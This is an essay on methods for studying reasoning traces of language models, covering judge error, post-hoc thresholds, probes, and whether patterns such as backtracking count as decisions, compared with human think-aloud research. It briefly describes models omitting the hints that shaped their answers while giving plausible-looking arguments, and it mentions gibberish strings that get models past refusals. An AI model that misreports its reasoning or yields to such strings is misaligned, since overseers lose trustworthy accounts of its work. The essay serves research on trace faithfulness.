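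Splitting problems into easy and hard ones helps, but it can introduce another bias. Lee, Queen and Zou call a problem hard if fewer than a third of their 12 models solved it. Correct traces on such problems will come mostly from the strongest models, so comparing correct and incorrect traces partly compares strong and weak models, each with its own habits. Comparing repeated attempts by one model at one problem removes this bias.

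### Rare labels and imperfect judges

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 steps really are changes of strategy. An LLM judge recognises 16 of them and wrongly labels 5% of the other 980, which is 49 steps. It therefore reports 65 changes of strategy, more than three times the true number, and only a quarter of them are real. In general,

$$r = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

where $\pi$ is the true share of steps with the label, $s$ is the share of those that the judge recognises, $f$ is the share of other steps that it labels wrongly, and $r$ is the share it reports. When $\pi$ is small, $r$ consists mostly of false alarms.

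A larger sample won't reveal the error. The usual 95% confidence interval around the reported 6.5% runs from about 5% to 8%, and the true value of 2% is well outside it. *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations* (2026) makes the general point that a valid confidence interval within a chosen representation doesn't show that the representation itself is valid.

Researchers who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

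$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

With $r = 0.065$, $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, this gives the correct value, 0.02. But the result is very sensitive to $f$. If the false-alarm rate is between 4 and 6%, the true share could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.3%. Even narrowing the false-alarm rate to that range requires people to check a random sample of about 1,800 steps.

*ReasonOps* finds that only 1.6% of backtracking passages change the strategy, which is about 21 of 1,294 passages. If the judge had wrongly given this label to 1% of the passages that kept the same strategy, about 13 of the 21 would be false. The 70 to 76% agreement between judges and the seven types doesn't measure this error, because it comes from a different labelling task. The conclusion that such changes are rare is still fairly safe. False alarms would make the true share smaller, and if the judge had recognised only one real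 change in four, the share would still be only about 6%. Comparisons between figures this small are much less reliable. The paper also gives 1.6% for hypothesizing passages, which is three passages out of 192.

### Windows and thresholds chosen afterwards

To test a claim about timing, such as that "Wait" tends to follow a drop in confidence, a researcher must decide how large a drop counts and how soon the word must follow. If "Wait" opens one step in 20 at random, any ten-step window has a 40% chance of containing the word. Finding "Wait" within ten steps after 40% of drops would then be no more than chance predicts, so the researcher also needs to know the rate in similar windows that follow no drop.

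Trying several definitions makes a false positive more likely. Five window lengths and four thresholds give 20 combinations. If each has a 5% chance of producing a significant result from noise, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Overlapping windows give related results, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. *Reasoning Theater* reports that its timing results changed substantially with the window. Arcuschin and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of their two thresholds, and the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 20.

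Lining up traces at their most striking moment can also make random variation look like a real effect. For example, a model's confidence might jump randomly between 0.4 and 0.6 throughout every trace. If a researcher averages the traces around the largest rise in each, the average will show a sudden jump from 0.4 to 0.6. Scalena and colleagues placed their commitment boundary at the largest rise in confidence, but random variation can't explain their result, because confidence stayed high afterwards.

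### Information that the model doesn't use

Suppose a model backtracks in 10 of 100 early steps and 40 of 100 late ones. A probe that detects only whether a step is late would score a random backtracking step above a random other step 70% of the time, counting ties as half. A researcher might conclude that the probe had found a signal for backtracking, when it had found only the model's representation of its position in the trace.

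Controlling for position rules out this explanation, but the model may still not use the information the probe detects. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues' probes don't show that the early lean towards yes or no produced the answers. To test that, the researchers would have to change the lean in the activations and see whether the answers changed.

### How to test a claimed pattern

Researchers can avoid most of these errors by planning the test before they look at the results. For example, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B seldom returned to live branches it had rejected, but this correlation doesn't show that writing the rejection made the model less likely to return.

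The researchers should first write down what counts as a return. In make-24, it could mean that the model combines the same numbers with the same operation, in any order, within the next 2,000 tokens. A program can check this without a judge. They should also decide in advance which traces to exclude, how to treat traces that end early, and how large a difference would matter. They can adjust these rules on one set of puzzles, but should test the claim on another.

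A test of whether rejecting an option keeps a model from returning to it also needs a baseline that uses only length and position. If a model has a 3% chance of returning to an old option at each step, it will return at least once 70% of the time when 40 steps remain, but only 26% of the time when 10 remain. Rejections late in a trace will therefore seem to prevent returns even if they have no effect. The claim that rejections prevent returns is worth considering only if, on the same puzzles, returns after rejections are rarer than the number of remaining steps predicts.

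The researchers should then apply the same rules to other models and tasks. At least one model should come from a different family and should not have been trained on the same teacher model's traces, since the traces of models trained on R1's output share many patterns. The researchers should use complete traces or analyse summaries separately.

Repeated runs show how much of the result is chance, but they are not independent of one another, because runs on the same puzzle tend to turn out alike. With $n$ puzzles, $m$ runs of each and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs on the same puzzle, the effective number of independent runs is roughly

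$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If runs of the same puzzle have a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 runs split across 20 puzzles have an effective sample size of about 93. Splitting them across 200 puzzles, with five runs each, would raise it to about 556 for the same amount of computing. Gema and colleagues account for this correlation by resampling whole scenarios instead of individual responses when they calculate their intervals.

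Finally, the researchers should intervene at the point where the model is about to reject an option. They could generate one set of continuations that begin with the rejection and another that begin with the model moving on without a verdict. Both openings should be sentences the model produced at that point, because the effects of handwritten ones can be unstable. If the model returns to the option in 30% of the first set and 50% of the second, the rejection probably matters. A third set, in which the model rejects some other option, would show whether the content of the rejection matters. If returns to the original option fall just as much in that set, any rejection has the same effect, and the model isn't tracking which option it ruled out.

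## Should these patterns be called decisions?

A written rejection can keep a model from returning to an option even if the reason in the text played no part. People who argue about whether to call that a decision are therefore often arguing about different claims. Three of them matter here, each stronger than the one before:

1. **The pattern predicts.** Someone who knows the pattern can forecast what the model will do on new problems better than someone who doesn't.
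2. **The pattern causes.** Altering it changes what the model does next.
3. **The model chooses for the reason it states.** In passage 3 of the make-24 trace, this would mean that the model dropped 3 × 8 because of the leftover 3 and 8.

A pattern that recurs and depends on the state of the problem supports the first claim. The second claim also requires the pattern to change what follows, and an internal counterpart to the pattern strengthens that claim. Passing all four tests doesn't establish the third claim. Suppose this puzzle was in the model's training data, and the model drops 3 × 8 because it has stored that the solution uses a fraction. The rejection could then pass every test, but the leftover numbers wouldn't be the reason for it.

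### Is prediction enough?

On one philosophical view, the first claim is enough to justify talk of choices. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. You treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. Someone with no idea how a chess program runs can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs, and *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies this to any such system "whatever its innards".

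The intentional stance can be applied even to a lectern, which is an obvious objection to it. We can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that the stance adds nothing here, because we already knew what the lectern would do. The same standard applies to traces. "The model writes 'Wait' because it has doubts" adds nothing if "it writes 'Wait' every few sentences" predicts the word equally well.

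The stance has a mixed record on traces. In make-24, Qwen3-8B often resumed options it had correctly ruled out, which a rational solver wouldn't do. In four-in-a-row, a rule that ignores lookahead predicted the models' moves best. The moves were predictable, but a reader of the traces probably wouldn't have guessed the rule.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact test. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. One example is a picture of 900 dots, printed in alternating runs of ten black and ten white, with some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but giving the rule and its exceptions takes fewer if there aren't too many exceptions.

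The test can be applied to backtracking with invented numbers. Suppose a model makes 1,000 answer proposals and turns back after half of them. Listing what it did takes 1,000 bits. For someone who already has the traces up to each proposal and knows which proposals are wrong, a rule shortens the list to about

$$L + n\,H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

where $L$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule, $n$ is the number of proposals and $e$ is the share of exceptions. If "it turns back when the proposal is wrong" takes 50 bits to state and fails 10% of the time, the total is 519 bits. If "it turns back in the first half of the trace" also takes 50 bits but fails 20% of the time, the total is 772. Both totals are below 1,000, so both rules describe real patterns, although only the first looks like a decision.

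Dennett accepts this result. Two people can bet on the same data using different patterns, allow for different error rates, and both make money. McAllister, another philosopher of science, asks how we can then tell whether a given pattern is evidence of something in the world. For traces, an experiment can often help. If a researcher inserts an error late in a trace, the first rule predicts that the model will turn back and the second predicts that it won't.

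Dennett's argument doesn't depend on the fourth test. *True Believers* separates the claim that behaviour contains a real pattern from the claim that a matching pattern inside the head produces it, and Dennett points out that doubting the second is no reason to doubt the first. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor would not call beliefs real without the inner pattern.

Dennett also argues that finding a predictive pattern of this kind means finding a causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts this better than its colour or lettering does. But we would have to change the sign to learn that its meaning draws the crowd. Reasoning traces need similar experiments, because prediction alone doesn't establish cause. In many studies, frequent reconsideration predicts wrong answers, yet banning words like "Wait" left the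 accuracy of several larger models about the same.

### Inferring a strategy from choices

Cognitive scientists often infer a strategy from choices alone. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) did this with a game that both people and models played. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable.

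If one press of button A shows red, the probability that A is the biased button rises from 25% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%. A perfect player always presses the available button most likely to be biased, names the most likely one at the end, and wins 67.8% of games. The researchers split each player's shortfall into a sampling loss, which comes from pressing uninformative buttons, and an inference loss, which comes from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results.

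| | Sampling loss, in percentage points | Inference loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 46 people | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Models with extended reasoning, on average | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People and reasoning models therefore did about equally well for different reasons. Across eight models, more reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points and the sampling loss by only 3.0.

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a compact rule to each player. For a player with perfect memory and no favourite button, the probability of naming button $k$ at the end is

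$$P(k) = \frac{p_k^{\,\kappa}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,\kappa}}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that $k$ is biased, given the evidence, and $\kappa$ measures how decisively the player uses that evidence. In the example above, a player with $\kappa = 1$ names A 37.5% of the time and a player with $\kappa = 3$ names it 66% of the time. Other numbers in the rule describe whether the player gives more weight to early or recent evidence, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last press. More reasoning generally raised $\kappa$ and made the weighting more even.

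For all 38 players (counting each setting of a model separately), the rule predicted held-out choices better than a baseline that used only the player's overall choice frequencies. This is good support for the first claim, but the baseline is weak, so the result doesn't show that this rule is the best description.

The evidence for the second claim is thinner. Raising the reasoning effort changed the choices, but it also changes much besides the fitted strategy. Guiomar and colleagues also looked for an internal counterpart in gpt-oss-20b. In one game, the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then A. At high effort, the model's activations moved from the region typical of C to the region typical of A by round 14, and at low effort they stayed near C. This is a single game, and the researchers call the evidence correlational. They took the activations from the last five tokens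 of the reasoning, where the model may already have written its choice.

The study also examines which buttons models choose, not the passages in their traces. To make the same case for backtracking, researchers would need a rule that predicts backtracking in new traces more accurately than length, position and the preceding words do.

### The case against

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating traces as thinking. Their position is narrower than their title suggests, since they accept that a trace may contain meaningful passages and deny only that it has to. Their arguments bear on different claims:

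| Argument | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes inside the model at "aha" | The pattern causes | Internal counterpart |
| Right answers often follow wrong or irrelevant steps | The model chooses for the stated reason | None directly |
| Length doesn't track difficulty | The pattern predicts | Dependence on the problem |
| Traces make people trust wrong answers | None | None |
| The patterns are learned style | The pattern predicts | Dependence on the problem |

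Now that researchers have looked inside the models, it is no longer plausible that words like "aha" never reflect anything happening there, although a particular "aha" may still reflect nothing. Ward and colleagues, for example, made a reasoning model backtrack more by steering it along a direction taken from activations before the point of backtracking.

Small models solved mazes well after training on either correct or unrelated traces, but Kambhampati and colleagues report that accuracy dipped when the training data mixed the two. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning. They also trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions through smaller steps that a program could check. The models often reached right answers after wrong steps, and training on wrong steps worked better than training on correct ones.

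These results seriously undermine the view that a sound-looking trace proves how the model got its answer. They are a weaker objection to the second claim, because a wrong step can still influence what follows, just as a person can base a decision on bad arithmetic.

Trace length fails the second test on unfamiliar problems. A small model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces when the grid had no walls at all, in many cases until it ran out of room. Guiomar and colleagues found something similar in a much larger model. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing a button to press and 2,000 to 5,000 when naming the biased one, although reasoning generally helps more with the second task. A model's choice of move may still depend on the problem even if the length of its trace doesn't. But the maze results show that a pattern can depend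 on the problem in familiar tasks and stop doing so in new ones, so the first claim needs testing on both.

In an experiment by some of the same researchers, people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right, if they saw the trace or a summary. This is a good reason to be careful about using the word "decision" with users, but it isn't evidence about what the model does.

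Kambhampati and colleagues offer a speculative alternative, which is that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, the model learns to write some extra text $PA$ that makes a correct solution more likely:

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

The extra text doesn't have to mean anything to a person, just as some strings of apparent gibberish can get models to answer requests they would normally refuse. But on this account the text still changes what follows, so the alternative is compatible with the second claim and conflicts only with the third. The researchers also exempt tool calls, such as a command to an outside program, because the program must be able to interpret them and their effects may be impossible to undo.

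### Are the patterns just learned style?

The simplest rival explanation is that models write "wait" and reject options because people do so in the text the models learn from. Kambhampati and colleagues call this imitation of "cultural routines", and expect the resemblance to human writing to fade as training increasingly rewards only the answer.

Some evidence fits this well. Backtracking in the small models depended on whether they opened with "Okay" or "To", and one "wait" tends to lead to others.

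Other evidence is harder to explain as style alone. OLMo-3's use of "wait" is affected by inserted errors, and Qwen3-8B learned to reverse out of some dead ends in mazes without a stock phrase.

A pattern can also be both a learned style and a decision. People mostly write "wait" when they have noticed something, so a model that imitates them well has to write it in the right places, which requires some way of detecting errors. A pharmacist who was taught to recheck unusual doses follows a learned routine but still decides whether a dose looks unusual. Style is a competing explanation only if the wording of the text, rather than the state of the problem, triggers the pattern.

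Researchers can test whether a model backtracks because of an error or because of the step's wording by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Suppose a model backtracks 60% of the time after a step with a wrong number. If it still does so 60% of the time when the step is reworded, but only 20% of the time when the number is corrected and the wording is kept, the error explains the backtracking. If the rate changes with the wording but not when the number is corrected, style is the better explanation.

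### What people say while they think

Psychologists had a similar problem with people. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had people talk aloud while solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. They turned the transcripts into problem-behaviour graphs. Each node represents what the person knows at one moment, and each operation, such as working out a column, leads to a new node on the right. When the person goes back to an earlier state, the graph repeats that state underneath and continues from there. The trees that researchers now build from reasoning traces closely resemble these graphs. Newell and Simon then wrote rules intended to reproduce each person's steps. They treated the rules as a theory of the person and the transcript as evidence for testing it.

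In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out when such speech is useful. They treat it as something a theory has to explain, like reaction times or eye movements, and don't assume that it describes the person's thinking accurately. In their model, people can report what they are attending to, which they hold in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 may therefore report the 315 and the 765 along the way. Someone adding 3 and 4 can report only the 7, because practice has made the step automatic.

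Verbal reports are most useful when people speak during the task and say only what is already on their minds. If the researcher asks for reasons, people may have to infer them, which can change how they do the task. Someone who mentions a subgoal unprompted gives better evidence of having used it than someone who answers yes when asked. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people revealed more of the steps in a decision when they spoke during it than when they recalled it afterwards.

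A reasoning trace seems to meet these conditions, since the model writes it in words, before the answer, and usually without being asked for reasons. But people often misreport the causes of their own behavior. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

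In an older experiment, people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, the experimenter casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the swinging cord with helping them. Some had also seen a useless hint earlier, and all of them credited that hint.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people don't observe the causes of their choices but name whatever cause seems plausible, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. Ericsson and Simon reply that these errors come from asking people for information they never attended to. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective, and that people may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

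The analogy with models holds in several ways. A trace can leave out automatic steps, and in the hint experiments models often gave a plausible argument and omitted the hint. The shoppers who chose stockings misreported their reasons, but nobody would say they hadn't chosen. If we call their choices decisions, a false or missing reason in a trace isn't enough to rule out using the word for models. It counts against the third claim but not the first two.

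### Where the analogy fails

A model's written tokens become input to its later computation. In Ericsson and Simon's model, thinking aloud may slow people down slightly but doesn't change how they solve the problem. Writing a trace can greatly improve a model's answers, as it did in Ballon and colleagues' experiments. A trace is therefore more like the written working of a person doing long multiplication, who writes down 315 and later adds it. The second claim is easier to support for a trace than for speech, because a researcher can change a written number such as the 315 and see whether the answer changes.

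The third claim is no easier to support. A model may use the numbers in its trace and ignore the comments around them. Ericsson and Simon's grounds for taking speech seriously also depend on the limits of human short-term memory, since people who can attend to only a few things tend to talk about those. A model can draw on activations from all the earlier tokens in its input, and it never puts most of those activations into words. Its training may also have rewarded the answer whether or not the trace reported what caused it.

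Researchers can test a stated reason more directly in a model than in a person, because they can restart the model from the same sentence hundreds of times, with and without the supposed cause. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different people, because someone who had seen the cord swing could not be retested as if they hadn't.

For passage 3, researchers could change the leftover numbers, as in the second test, across many puzzles that the model is unlikely to have seen in training, which would make a memorised solution an unlikely explanation. They could test the stated reason further by altering the activations that carry those numbers.

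When Cheng and colleagues steered Olmo towards confidence in one experiment, it kept its answer of 107 instead of reopening it. Something related to confidence therefore affected whether the model turned back, which supports the second claim but leaves the third open. Without steering, Olmo doubted its answer and gave as its reason that this was an Olympiad problem. That may have been a plausible explanation for a doubt that came from elsewhere, like the shoppers' explanations, or a real reason that the steering overrode. Researchers could test this by removing every sign that the problem came from a competition and checking whether Olmo doubts 107 just as often.
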